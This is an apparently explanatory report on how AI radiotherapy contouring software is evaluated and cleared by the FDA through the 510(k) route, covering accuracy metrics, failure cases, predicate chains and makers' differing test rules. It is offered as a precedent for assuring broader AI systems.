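# Regulatory clearance of radiotherapy contouring software as a precedent for assuring AI systems

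## Automated contouring and what can go wrong with it

Contouring software marks the outlines of organs, and sometimes of tumours, on the scans hospitals use to plan radiotherapy. Most current products do this with neural networks trained on scans outlined by experts. Regulators treat the software as a medical device, so its maker needs their permission (in the United States, usually a "clearance") before hospitals can use it on patients. Its regulation is therefore an example of public authorities already checking a learned model before use and controlling how it changes afterwards.

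### From scan to treatment

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with radiation that also harms the healthy tissue it passes through. About 40% of people with cancer in England had radiotherapy between 2013 and 2019, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), guidance from NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new technology.

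Planning starts with a CT scan, a stack of X-ray cross-sections of the body. Staff then draw contours on these slices, which can number a hundred, according to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), a study of staff who work with AI tools. Some contours mark target volumes, the regions meant to receive the prescribed dose. Doctors build these up in layers: the gross tumour volume is the tumour they can see or feel; the clinical target volume adds tissue where cancer has probably spread unseen; and the planning target volume adds a margin for movement and imprecise positioning. Other contours mark organs at risk, the healthy organs near the tumour whose dose must be limited, such as the spinal cord or the salivary glands.

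A planning program then works out beam angles, shapes and intensities that give the target its dose and keep each organ under its limit. *Clinical Use of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence-Based Software for Autocontouring* (Hoque, Pirrone and colleagues, 2023) examines prostate treatments at an Italian cancer centre. The clinical target volume was the whole prostate, with a margin of 5 mm around it, or 3 mm towards the back. Patients received 60 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in 20 sessions, five a week, with a new scan before each session to align them.

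The planning program uses the contours to locate the boundaries of the tumour and the spinal cord. If a contour misses an edge of the tumour, that edge may get too little radiation. The program also doesn't account for any part of an organ left outside its contour when limiting the dose to that organ.

Heggebø, Hellebust and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*. Experts from twelve hospitals in Norway and Sweden drew contours for the same two brain tumour patients, and the researchers laid the outlines over the same dose plans. Doses to most organs stayed within their limits. But in seven of the 40 pairings of a plan with an expert's target, the clinical target volume fell short of the trial's requirement of 51.3 gray to 99% of its volume. Two of the seven narrowly missed the requirement. In the worst case, the dose to 99% of the volume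 was only 23.8 gray. Had that expert's outline been correct, the plan would have badly undertreated part of the region at risk.

### How far experts agree, and how to measure it

There is no answer key for a patient's contours, and experts draw them differently. *Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk* (Baier, Koelbl and colleagues, 2026) compares the contours that ten senior radiation oncologists drew for one patient with throat cancer. The high-dose target ranged from 87 to 659 cm³, and the left parotid, a salivary gland, from 12.0 to 29.2 cm³. Some of the variation came from differences over anatomy. For the inner ear, one doctor outlined all of the surrounding bone and another outlined a small central portion on two slices. Habit also played a part, as four of the ten added a safety margin of up to 6 mm around the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves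 cross. The study did not prescribe a guideline or a dose, which probably widened the differences.

The usual measure of agreement is the Dice score. For two contours A and B it is

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the volume inside A and |A∩B| the volume inside both. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). A second measure, the mean distance to agreement (MDA), is the average distance in millimetres between the two surfaces.

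The two can give very different impressions of the same mistake. Take an organ shaped like a sphere of radius R millimetres, and a contour that lies 1 mm too far in all round. The overlap is simply the smaller sphere, so

Dice = 2(R − 1)³ / ((R − 1)³ + R³)

For a radius of 5 mm this gives 2 × 64 / (64 + 125), or about 0.68. For a radius of 30 mm it gives about 0.95. The MDA is 1 mm in both cases. The same error therefore scores much lower on a small organ. It is also worse by volume, since the contour leaves out 49% of the small sphere and 10% of the large one. The small sphere is a realistic example because it is about the size of an optic chiasm.

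For large organs, by contrast, a high Dice score can hide a serious error. Cutting a cap about 11.5 mm deep off one side of the 30 mm sphere again gives a Dice score of 0.95, but the error could matter a great deal if the beam passes on that side. Researchers therefore often add the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the two surfaces, which would be 1 mm for the first mistake and 11.5 mm for the second.

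Against a consensus contour, the Scandinavian experts' median Dice score was 0.92 for the brainstem in both patients, but 0.47 and 0.64 for the optic chiasm. The chiasm's smaller size accounts for part of the difference, but size cannot explain why the largest contour of one patient's left tear gland was 16 times the size of the smallest. In *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* (2025), four physicians averaged below 0.6 on the tumour and above 0.8 on the brainstem. The two had similar average volumes, but the tumour's boundary is harder to see.

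Five experts in the Scandinavian study negotiated the consensus contour. They first drew separately, with volumes that differed up to fourfold for some organs, and then settled their differences slice by slice. Heggebø and colleagues say the result is a reference, not the ground truth. Any test that scores software against expert contours has the same limit, because it measures how far the software's contours are from an informed opinion.

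### How the software draws a contour

The hospital sends the CT or MR scan to a server on site or in the cloud. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each with a brightness value. A segmentation network assigns every voxel a label such as "bladder", "rectum" or "background".

Many products use a U-Net or a close variant, a design that Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025) outline in *Contouring in transition*. The first half of the network shrinks the image in stages, which loses detail but captures the larger pattern, such as about where the bladder should be in the pelvis. The second half enlarges the result back to full resolution. Direct links between matching stages of the two halves carry the fine detail across, so that edges end up in the right place. A 3D U-Net processes a block of neighbouring slices at once. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's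 parameters until its labels come close to the experts' contours, so the network also learns those experts' conventions about where an organ stops.

Simpler routines then tidy the output. In Varian's Ethos system, these routines may keep only the largest connected piece of an organ, fill holes, smooth the surface and remove overlaps between neighbouring organs (Finnegan, Quinn and colleagues, 2025, *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool*). The borders of the labelled regions become contours and go back to the planning system.

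A clinician checks, edits and approves the software's contours, and NICE makes this review a condition of use in the NHS. The contours usually need minor edits or none. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, a study across NHS departments by Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026), first reviewers judged that 15.9% of 396 contour sets needed no edits, 64.4% needed minor edits and 3.5% needed major edits.

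The older atlas-based method uses a library of carefully contoured scans from past patients instead of a trained model. It warps a stored scan to fit the new one and applies the same warp to the stored contours. This works when the new patient resembles the old ones. *Clinical assessment of a novel machine‐learning automated contouring tool for radiotherapy planning* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a machine-learning product from Siemens with an atlas product whose libraries held 30 to 40 patients each. On the brain, both scored 0.97 against manual contours. On the rectum, whose shape varies from person to person, the machine-learning product scored 0.72 and the atlas product 0.52. On the thin left optic nerve, the scores were 0.53 and 0.21.

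### Where it fails

Heggebø and colleagues also ran a commercial network on their two patients, and its Dice scores fell within the human experts' range for every organ it could draw. But a score within that range can still reflect a poor contour. For one patient's right tear gland, the software outlined 0.02 cm³ where the consensus had 0.36 cm³. Its Dice score of 0.12 was within the human range only because the lowest-scoring expert got 0.

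Larger tests have revealed occasional gross failures. Finnegan and colleagues ran Ethos on the scans of 223 past patients at a Sydney hospital, and 74% of its contours had an MDA below 2.5 mm. In a few cases the contour included the wrong anatomy or missed a large part of the organ. The spinal cord had the most failures, with five, and an overdose there can paralyse the patient. Many of the failures occurred in patients with unusual anatomy, including one with severe scoliosis whose liver and kidney contours were inaccurate. Breathing artefacts in the scans also caused problems. A good average reveals little about how well the software works for such patients, who may also be scarce in the network's training data.

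Geometric scores are also an unreliable guide to harm. The Sydney team used a variant of Dice that measures the share of the two surfaces that agrees to within 3 mm. The spinal cord scored higher than the rectum, 0.89 against 0.78, yet the average error in the dose to the most heavily irradiated 2 cm³ was 8.5% for the cord and 1.0% for the rectum. A contouring error of several millimetres can be harmless where the dose is even, while a smaller error matters where the dose falls steeply.

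Some apparent errors are disagreements about definition. The Sydney department drew the chest wall 2.5 cm thick, while Ethos drew it 2.0 cm thick. Hu and colleagues found that the Siemens tool's larynx contour scored only 0.41 against their own, and that correcting it took an average of 125 seconds, compared with 69 seconds to draw a new one. Hospitals differ in where they place the boundaries of the larynx, so a tool may follow its maker's guideline and still be wrong for the hospital that bought it.

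Some mistakes would not show up in any comparison of shapes. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (2025) reports a case in which staff did not change the software's default name for a set of lymph nodes to the hospital's own label, which included the dose level. The plan then gave the nodes a lower dose. At the same hospital, staff were sometimes unsure whether anyone had checked the automatic contours before a plan went for approval. Even a reviewer who does check may accept a poor contour too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

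### Use and time saved

Hospitals have adopted the software despite these problems. Vorbach and colleagues surveyed radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries in summer 2024. Of the 163 who completed the survey, 65.7% said their clinic used AI contouring routinely, though only 12% of those invited took part. A newer American survey, *ROECSG report* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026), found that 60 of 80 respondents used AI for contouring. Its respondents came from a mailing list and a professional meeting, so it probably overstates use across the field.

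The main appeal of automated contouring is that it saves time. Among users in the German-language survey, 88.8% reported a saving on organs at risk, and 41.1% put it at 11 to 20 minutes a case. Timed measurements also show a saving. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (2025), Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues had 11 dosimetrists (specialists in treatment planning) contour 12 organs in each of 20 head and neck patients. This took a median of 55 minutes per patient by hand, compared with 17 minutes to review and adjust the software's contours. With processing time included, the saving was 51%. Most of the dosimetrists who adjusted the software's contours had already drawn the same patients by hand, which may have made them faster. The adjusted contours also varied less from person to person.

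For target volumes, only 22.4% of users in the German-language survey said that automatic structures saved them time. Faster contouring also does not necessarily bring treatment forward. Inverarity and colleagues followed 626 patients in eight NHS departments and found that contouring took a median of 0 days with AI and 3 without. But the wait from planning scan to first treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for department and tumour site. Many departments held their review sessions at fixed times, so finished contours had to wait for the next session.

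Contouring is in many ways an easy case for assurance. The task is narrow, experts can do it themselves for comparison, and a clinician sees every result before it affects a patient. But updates can still matter a lot. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of failed contours fell by about 81% when a Beijing cancer hospital replaced the network in its home-built system. A rule against updates would have preserved those failures, while a rule allowing any update would have offered no protection if the new network had been worse. General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, makes this problem harder because its makers cannot list everything people will do with it and they change it far more often. Can the methods regulators and hospitals use to assure contouring software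 also work for AI systems with wider uses and faster updates?

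## How contouring software reaches the US market

In the United States, contouring software usually reaches hospitals through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, rather than prove from scratch that the product is safe and effective. Varian, a large maker of radiotherapy equipment, took this route with AI Contouring, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 10 July as K261306.

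### From risk class to clearance letter

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Contouring software is in class II, which covers moderate-risk devices and usually requires 510(k) clearance. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as replacement heart valves, and generally requires premarket approval.

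Contouring software reaches the US market under 21 CFR 892.2050, a regulation that originally covered software for storing and displaying scans. It now covers "medical image management and processing systems", but in 2020 the FDA's letters still used its former title, "picture archiving and communications system". Class II devices may have to meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. According to FDA records republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the special controls here are voluntary standards for image formats, image compression and display test patterns. None of them sets a level of accuracy for a contour, so accuracy has to be judged by comparison with the predicate.

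Within this regulation, the FDA files most contouring software under the product code QKB. The code's definition in the FDA's *TPLC*, a public database on devices before and after they reach the market, covers software that processes images for radiotherapy, including AI trained on scans. It excludes adaptive algorithms and any software whose main purpose is to calculate doses or optimise plans.

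The maker chooses the predicate. Varian chose the March 2025 version of AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, a contouring product from its parent company, Siemens Healthineers. Varian also named a reference device, Siemens's syngo.via RT Image Suite, as a source of test methods and benchmark scores, but the legal comparison is only with the predicate.

To pass that comparison, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and leave the device as safe and effective as the predicate. Varian argued that both programs use deep learning to outline structures on CT and MR scans for trained professionals, and that its own program reused Siemens algorithms without changing them. It supported the argument with tests against expert contours.

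FDA staff then review the file. Varian received a decision in 81 days. 510k Database's *FDA Product Code QKB*, a third-party list from May 2026, gives an average review time of 158 days, and the 24 newest clearances on it took between 27 and 275 days.

The clearance letter allows Varian to sell the product for the uses the company stated, subject to continuing duties. Varian must register with the FDA each year, keep its labelling truthful, report adverse events, and run a quality system that covers design, defective products and corrective action. The FDA also warns in the letter that finding the device equivalent does not mean it has determined that the device meets the law's other requirements. A separate rule forbids manufacturers from presenting clearance as official approval.

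### The heavier routes

If a new kind of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA judges the device on its own evidence. If the evidence is good enough, the FDA creates a new device type, and later products can use the device as a predicate. If the FDA puts the new type in class II, it also sets special controls for that type.

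Premarket approval is more demanding. The maker must use evidence about its own product, usually including clinical trials, to give reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective. It cannot rely on the product's similarity to another device.

Mirada Medical, a British company with one of the earliest deep-learning contouring products, needed neither route in 2018 because it could cite its own older program as a predicate. As a result, the FDA still raises demands for accuracy tests of contours in its review of each file, whereas a De Novo classification would have let it write those tests into the special controls.

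### Intended use as a safety measure

Much of the safety case depends on how hospitals are supposed to use the software. The file that the FDA (2025) published on Varian's predicate, a Siemens program, is typical. The program outlines a fixed list of structures on adults' scans and is "not intended to automatically detect or contour lesions". Its users are trained medical professionals, who must review, edit and accept the contours in other software before using them to plan treatment.

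Each of these limits removes some risk. Review gives a trained person the chance to correct a bad contour. The ban on contouring lesions stops the software from drawing tumour boundaries, where experts often disagree and a mistake can leave cancer untreated. The ban also separates contouring products from software that detects or diagnoses disease, which has other FDA product codes.

But the limits are mostly instructions to users. Staff using the Siemens program can confirm or reject the contours in a preview window, or send them to the planning system without confirming them. They must still review the contours there, but only the instructions require this.

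The software can still contribute to target volumes despite the bar on lesions, because many products outline lymph node regions, which doctors often include in the clinical target volume.

### From organs to tumours

Some products were never barred from contouring lesions. In March 2021 the FDA cleared VBrain, from the American company Vysioneer, under the same product code. Imaging Technology News (2021) reported that the company called it the first AI product to contour tumours. VBrain makes initial contours of brain tumours that doctors have already diagnosed. According to the record at Innolitics, it is only for contouring the gross tumour volume, not for detecting tumours for diagnosis.

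Siemens followed five years later. On 10 April the FDA (2026) cleared a version of AI-Rad Companion that outlines known brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. Varian's AI Contouring, cleared three months later, also outlines them. Both companies used the March 2025 Siemens version as their predicate, although that version excluded lesions.

They could do this because the FDA distinguishes a device's intended use (its general purpose) from its indications for use (the particular conditions and patients it is for). Siemens listed "modified indications for use" among its changes but said the intended use was unchanged. Varian described its intended use as "similar" to the predicate's. In general terms, all three programs outline structures for treatment planning, and the FDA accepted the argument.

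The new indication covers only "known" metastases, meaning those a doctor has already diagnosed. But the software receives only a scan, so it has to find the tumours to outline them. Varian measured the share of metastases that its software found, and it tells users that a physician or radiologist must review any that were not in the diagnosis. The restriction therefore applies to how doctors use the output, while the network performs something close to detection.

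The patient group has widened as well. The 2025 Siemens file restricts the program to adults. Siemens dropped that restriction in April 2026 but noted that it had validated the algorithms only in adults. Varian's product also has no age restriction, only a remark that contouring works best with adults. Varian's summary attributes the same wording to the predicate and marks the two products as identical on this point, which contradicts the predicate's own file.

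### A chain of predicates

The FDA's files make it possible to follow such changes back to 2018.

| Cleared | Product | Predicate | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Mirada Workflow Box, with DLCExpert | Mirada RTx | Machine-learning contours |
| July 2020 | MIM Contour ProtégéAI | Mirada Workflow Box and MIM on Linux | Machine-learning contours in MIM's own software |
| November 2020 | Siemens AI-Rad Companion Organs RT | Manteia AccuContour | A dedicated Siemens product for organs on CT |
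| October 2022 | Siemens, new version | November 2020 version | 29 head and neck structures |
| March 2025 | Siemens, new version | April 2024 version | 37 CT structures, for a total of 203 |
| April 2026 | Siemens, new version | March 2025 version | Brain organs and known brain metastases on MR |
| July 2026 | Varian AI Contouring | Siemens, March 2025 version | Known brain metastases on MR |

Mirada's Workflow Box included a deep-learning component, DLCExpert, whereas its predicate, RTx, drew contours with the older atlas-based method. In its summary, Mirada described Workflow Box's automated image processing as a subset of RTx's, although its comparison table lists machine-learning contouring only for Workflow Box. Mirada reported that its tests had succeeded but published no accuracy scores. An outside organisation reviewed the file under an FDA programme, and the decision took 26 days,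 according to 510k Database's *K181572 Workflow Box*. When the FDA created the code QKB, it reassigned Workflow Box to that code without reviewing the file again.

MIM Software, an American company, then used Workflow Box as one of its two predicates, according to Innolitics' *Contour ProtegeAI*. Siemens used later versions of MIM's product as reference devices in 2022 and 2025, and the 2025 version of Siemens' own product became Varian's predicate. This chain of comparisons therefore connects Varian's product to a 2018 file in which a neural network was treated as equivalent to an atlas program.

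Siemens's own line began with a version whose predicate was AccuContour, a product of the Chinese company Manteia that the FDA had cleared in February 2020. Most later steps in the table are small, but together they took the product from contouring organs on CT to contouring tumours on MR. In each of its files from 2020, 2022, 2025 and 2026, Siemens described the intended use as equivalent to the predicate's or unchanged.

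### How many clearances

At the start of May 2026, the FDA's database listed 41 clearances for QKB. The third-party list had 46 entries since 2018, all of them cleared. The FDA's QKB entries lack some of the oldest clearances, including those for Workflow Box and AccuContour, which explains at least part of the difference.

Neither figure counts products, since Siemens alone has five clearances for successive versions of one program. The 46 out of 46 is also not a pass rate, because the FDA's public database omits submissions that the agency refused or that makers withdrew. Some contouring software is also cleared under other codes. Siemens's 2025 file cites a program called AI Segmentation, which the FDA cleared in 2021 under MUJ, a code for radiotherapy systems.

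Varian's clearance in July brought the total to at least 47, and more have followed. In late November, *FDA Clears Automated CT Contouring Software for Radiation Therapy Planning* (Hall, 2026) reported the clearance of PV-iCurve Pro. Its maker, PVmed, says the software contours more than 200 structures on CT, including organs at risk and lymph node regions.

### Does equivalence pass on weak evidence?

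Critics of the 510(k) route object that small differences between each device and its predicate can add up over a series of clearances, a problem known as predicate creep. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicates of 98 AI devices that triage, detect or diagnose disease on medical images. One chain began with OsteoDetect, a program for finding bone fractures that had reached the market through De Novo classification. Two breast cancer products used it as their predicate, and one of them, Transpara, became the most common predicate for later breast cancer software.

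Youssef and colleagues found the mismatches among 25 devices that help with diagnosis, and found none when they traced the other 73 back to their origins. They left out the class of image-processing software that includes contouring. Their study therefore shows what the 510(k) route allows, but it is not evidence that contouring products are unsafe.

The weakness with contouring software is that a new product has to come close to an older one, which may itself have had little public evidence behind it, as with DLCExpert. Small losses could also add up over generations. MIM's test in 2020 allowed an average Dice score up to 0.1 below the predicate's. If three generations in a row used that whole allowance, a score of 0.85 could fall to 0.55 without failing a test, and a comparison with the latest predicate would not by itself reveal the decline. Siemens's line shows no such decline between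 2020 and 2022. Innolitics gives a median score of 0.85 for the first version, and its *AI-Rad Companion Organs RT* gives the same score for the second.

The argument for the lighter route is that the task is bounded, a clinician reviews every result, and requiring a clinical trial for every version would hold back improvements. The public files also understate the evidence. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the summaries leave out most of the information that an application may contain. That is some reassurance about the FDA's review, but the omissions also prevent outsiders from checking the comparison themselves.

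Clinician review is a fairly strong defence for organs at risk, because a clinician who knows where the kidney is can see and fix a wrong contour. It is weaker for brain metastases, because a small tumour that the software misses leaves no contour to correct. The reviewer has to notice the missed tumour, and comparing the software's Dice scores with those of a predicate device does not measure how often reviewers do.

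## What is tested before clearance

Makers of contouring software get most of their evidence from stored scans. They run the new version on scans that were not used to train it, score how closely its contours match experts' contours, and compare the scores with a pass mark. Makers propose their own pass marks, and the FDA reviews them separately for each submission. The marks differ widely, and some are easy to reach.

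MIM Software's Contour ProtégéAI+ is a useful case because MIM published both its rule and its scores for each structure. The FDA (2026) cleared the version discussed here on 27 March as K253270. That version added two networks, one that outlines 17 structures on MR scans of the brain and one that updates an earlier network and outlines 11 structures on CT scans of the male pelvis.

### The scans and the reference contours

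MIM tested the two networks on 189 images from seven US institutions. Just over half the images came from the South. Half of the patients were over 60, and only 6.9%, about 13 people, were between 20 and 40. GE and Siemens scanners produced more than four fifths of the images, while Philips scanners produced about nine images. The brain images all came from one institution, so the brain results cannot show how well the network performs on images taken with another hospital's scanner settings.

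MIM tracked every image to make sure that none was in both the training set and the test set. This prevents the network from being scored on scans it learned from. Keeping the sets separate does not correct for a narrow sample, and MIM advises closer review for younger patients because its data included few of them.

For some scans, MIM used the contours from the patient's original treatment plan as the reference, without editing them. For others, a dosimetrist drew new contours, a team of dosimetrists reviewed them, and a radiation oncologist then reviewed them separately. Contours that failed review went back for redrawing. MIM does not report how many scans fell into each group, which matters because an unedited clinical contour reflects the habits of whoever drew it.

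### The comparator

The legal predicate was MIM's own February 2025 version of the software, but the tests compared the new networks with MIM Maestro, an atlas program that the company submitted to the FDA in 2007. MIM built Maestro's atlases from the same scans that it used to train the networks.

Comparing every version with an atlas prevents small losses from one version to the next from adding up unnoticed for long. But the atlas is a weak baseline, as Hu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods showed, so a new network could be clearly worse than the one it replaces and still do better than the atlas. MIM's public summary has no scores comparing the new pelvic network with the old one, although its plan for future changes requires such a comparison when the company retrains a network.

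### Showing that a product is not worse

MIM used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new product is worse than a comparator by more than a stated margin. MIM therefore did not have to prove that its networks were better than the atlas.

An ordinary test for a difference would be too easy to pass, because with only a few scans, even a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance. A maker could then present that result as proof that the two products are equal. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new product is worse by at least the margin, and the maker needs enough data to rule this out.

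For the Dice score, the calculation has this general form:

L = (D₁ − D₂) − z × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

D₁ and D₂ are the average scores of the new software and the atlas, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of those scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scans, and z sets the level of confidence. L is the lower bound of the difference, roughly the worst result for the new software that is consistent with the data. A structure passes if L is above −0.1. For the MDA, where a higher figure is worse, MIM instead calculates an upper bound, which must be below 2 mm.

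Widely varying scores and small samples both lower L, so a maker with little data finds it harder to pass. MIM also set a minimum sample size, and a test with a smaller sample does not count as a pass.

The margins allow more error than they seem to. If a contour of a sphere with a radius of 5 mm, about the size of an optic chiasm, lies 2 mm too far in all round, its MDA is 2 mm, but it leaves out 78% of the organ's volume and has a Dice score of 0.36. For 15 of the 17 brain structures, the 2 mm margin is larger than the atlas's average error. On the spinal cord, where the atlas's error averaged 0.80 mm, a network that averaged 2.5 mm could have passed with enough scans. The actual network averaged 0.43 mm, far better than the rule required. MIM's summary gives no clinical reason for either margin.

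### Two passes out of three

In the third test, trained medical professionals outside the company rated each contour from 1 to 5. A 1 means the contour is unusable, a 2 means it needs major edits, a 3 means it needs minor edits that take less time than starting from scratch, and a 5 means it is usable as it is. The pass mark is an average of 3. Nearly all the published averages are simple fractions such as 4.33, 4.75 or 2.6, so each probably comes from only a few ratings.

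A structure can go into the product if it passes at least two of the three tests. Two brain structures show how this works:

| | Pass mark | Optic chiasm | Left cochlea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Dice, network and atlas | | 0.62 and 0.49 | 0.20 and 0.13 |
| Lower bound of Dice difference | Above −0.1 | −0.09 (pass) | −0.08 (too few scans to count) |
| Average MDA, network and atlas | | 0.85 and 1.18 mm | 1.55 and 1.85 mm |
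| Upper bound of MDA difference | Below 2 mm | 0.29 mm (pass) | 0.42 mm (pass) |
| Average user score | At least 3 | 2.6 (fail) | 4.75 (pass) |
| Outcome | Two passes | Included | Included |

On the optic chiasm, the network's average Dice score was 0.13 higher than the atlas's, but the data were also consistent with a score 0.09 lower, so the structure passed by only 0.01. Users rated its contours 2.6 on average, which suggests that many needed major edits. The product still included the chiasm because it had passed the two statistical tests.

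Those two tests are not independent, because both measure the network against the same atlas. An atlas that does badly on an organ makes both easier to pass. The users instead judged whether the contour was good enough to work from. However, 0.62 is not a poor score for this organ, on which the Scandinavian experts also agreed poorly.

The left cochlea, part of the inner ear, has the opposite pattern. Its Dice score of 0.20 means that the two contours barely overlap, yet users rated it 4.75, the joint highest score for the brain network. The organ's small size explains some of this mismatch. The users may have been right that the contours needed little work, or they may have missed that a tiny outline was slightly out of place. MIM's published results are not enough to tell which.

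Of the 28 structures, 15 passed all three tests. Another 12 had too few scans for one of the statistical tests and passed on the other two. One of these 12 was the sigmoid colon, the last bend of the bowel before the rectum. The network's contours for it were on average 9.18 mm from the reference, but the sample was too small for the MDA test to count, so the structure passed on its Dice result and a user score of 3.2.

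There is a good case for some flexibility because, given Dice's weaknesses, requiring a pass on every measure would exclude some useful contours. But a passing user score could still be mandatory. If MIM had required a user score of at least 3 and a pass on either Dice or MDA, it would have kept 27 of the 28 structures, all but the optic chiasm.

### Editing time

MIM also tested each network as a whole, using added path length. This is the length of outline a person would have to draw to turn the software's contours into the reference contours. MIM chose it because earlier research had found that it correlates with the time people spend on corrections.

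The pelvic network needed 36% less added outline than the atlas on average, and 21.5% less at the upper bound of the estimate. The brain network needed 28% less on average, but 3.6% more at the upper bound. MIM could therefore rule out a large increase in editing for the brain, though it could not show with the same confidence that editing would fall.

The measure is more useful for hospital budgeting than for assessing patient safety. It adds up the corrections across all the structures in a network, so organs with long outlines dominate the total and a badly placed cochlea adds very little. It also gives every millimetre the same weight, however steeply the dose changes there.

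### Subgroups

To look for weaknesses that would not show in an average, MIM compared results by sex, age, scanner manufacturer and use of contrast agent (a substance that makes some tissues stand out on a scan). For the pelvic network, it also compared results by US region.

The pelvic network did worse on women, but MIM does not intend it for them and directs users to a separate female network. It also did slightly worse on scans from GE and Philips machines, scans with contrast, and scans from the West. The brain network did slightly worse on scans without contrast. MIM judged these reductions minor and reported that all structures with at least three scans were still "clinically" non-inferior, but it published no scores for the subgroups.

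Three scans are very few for this purpose. If the software failed badly on one patient in ten in a subgroup, a sample of three would contain no failures 73% of the time. The analysis can catch a large drop in performance that affects nearly everyone in a group, but it is likely to miss the occasional gross failures that Finnegan and colleagues found in patients with unusual anatomy.

### What other makers had to show

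Other makers used quite different rules.

| Product | Year cleared | Standard for a contour | Separate rating by clinicians | Test of radiation dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ | 2026 | Two of three: Dice and MDA against an atlas, user score | Part of the rule | None reported |
| Siemens AI-Rad Companion Organs RT | 2025 | Average Dice within 3% of the predicate; a baseline for new organs | None reported | None reported |
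| Radformation AutoContour | 2024 | Average Dice above 0.8, 0.65 or 0.5, depending on organ size | Average of at least 3 out of 5 | None reported |
| GE Auto Segmentation | 2023 | A separate Dice threshold for each organ | Three practitioners, no scores published | None reported |
| MD Anderson Radiation Planning Assistant | 2023 | Dose limits met about as often as in clinical plans; some geometric tests | None reported | Yes |

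Siemens compared its new version with its previous one. In the file that the FDA (2025) published, it reported tests on 579 CT scans from five continents, a much broader sample than MIM's. The new version had to outline every organ that the old one did, with a difference in average Dice of less than 3%. This limit is tighter than MIM's 0.1, and the comparator is stronger. But the limit applies to averages and makes no allowance for chance, so a maker is not penalized for using a small sample. Siemens also did not publish the old version's scores alongside the new one's, so readers cannot check the comparison.

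New organs had no earlier version to match. Siemens took reference scores from the literature and from other cleared products, subtracted 5% for Dice or 0.1 mm for a surface distance similar to the MDA, and required the software's score on the new organ to be better than the result. The company did not publish these baselines. One group of lymph nodes in the chest met the standard with an average Dice score of 0.38 and an average surface error of 5.3 mm. Most new organs had about 30 test scans. A test of that size would miss a gross failure that affects one patient in 100 about three times in four. Siemens measured a failure rate but gave no figure for it.

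Radformation, an American company, used fixed thresholds instead of a comparison. Its AutoContour product, which the FDA (2024) cleared in December 2024, had to exceed an average Dice score of 0.8 on large organs, 0.65 on medium ones and 0.5 on small ones. Two physicists and a dosimetrist drew the reference contours. The company tested its networks twice, first on scans it had set aside from its training data and then on scans from other sources. Clinical experts also rated the software's contours in the second test, giving those for CT structures an average of 4.57 out of 5.

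A weak comparator cannot lower a fixed threshold, but which threshold applies depends on how the maker classifies the structure. In its first round of MR tests, Radformation listed the urethra and the rectal spacer (a gel that doctors inject to push the rectum away from the prostate) as medium structures, with a threshold of 0.65. In the second round, it listed both as small, with a threshold of 0.5. The urethra scored 0.56 and the spacer scored 0.51 across five scans, so both would have failed under the original classification.

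Radformation also published a figure it labelled the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval. In its main CT table, this is the average minus 1.645 standard deviations, which describes how low an individual scan might score rather than how uncertain the average is. That is arguably more useful to a hospital, but the rule for passing did not take it into account. The arteries that supply the pelvis, for instance, passed in the first round with an average of 0.66 and a lower bound of 0.20. If scores followed a bell curve, about one scan in 20 would score below 0.20.

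GE set a separate threshold for each of 40 structures and tested its software on 302 scans, according to Innolitics' *Auto Segmentation*, which reproduces the FDA's file. Where it could, GE based the thresholds on scores published for products that the FDA had already cleared. Some of those products were atlas programs, which led to very low thresholds, such as a Dice score of 0.117 for the optic chiasm. GE's software scored 0.44 on that structure, which would have failed Radformation's threshold for a small structure.

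On five other structures, GE's average fell below its own threshold. The oral cavity had the largest gap, at 0.874 against a threshold of 0.910. The other four were the brainstem, the jawbone, the pituitary gland and part of the throat muscles. The gaps are small and probably matter little to patients. GE concluded that overall performance was in line with the predicate and similar products, and the FDA cleared the device. In this case, the thresholds were evidence for an overall judgement, not requirements that each had to be met.

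Each maker used its own scans and reference contours, so scores from different files are not directly comparable, but the rules for passing are. A contour that is good enough for one maker could fail under another's rule. MIM's left cochlea contour, at 0.20, is well below the 0.5 that Radformation required for small structures.

### Testing the dose

None of these four makers reported whether their contours led to a safe treatment plan. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston reported this for its Radiation Planning Assistant, which both draws contours and produces the plan. The center had a particular reason to test the dose, because for simple treatments the program makes a plan before anyone has reviewed the contours.

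Innolitics' *Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA)* describes the centre's method, which used scans and treatment plans from past patients at five sites. For cervical cancer, researchers took scans in date order from 1 January 2022 until they had enough, which made it harder to choose easy cases. If there were too few, they went back to earlier years.

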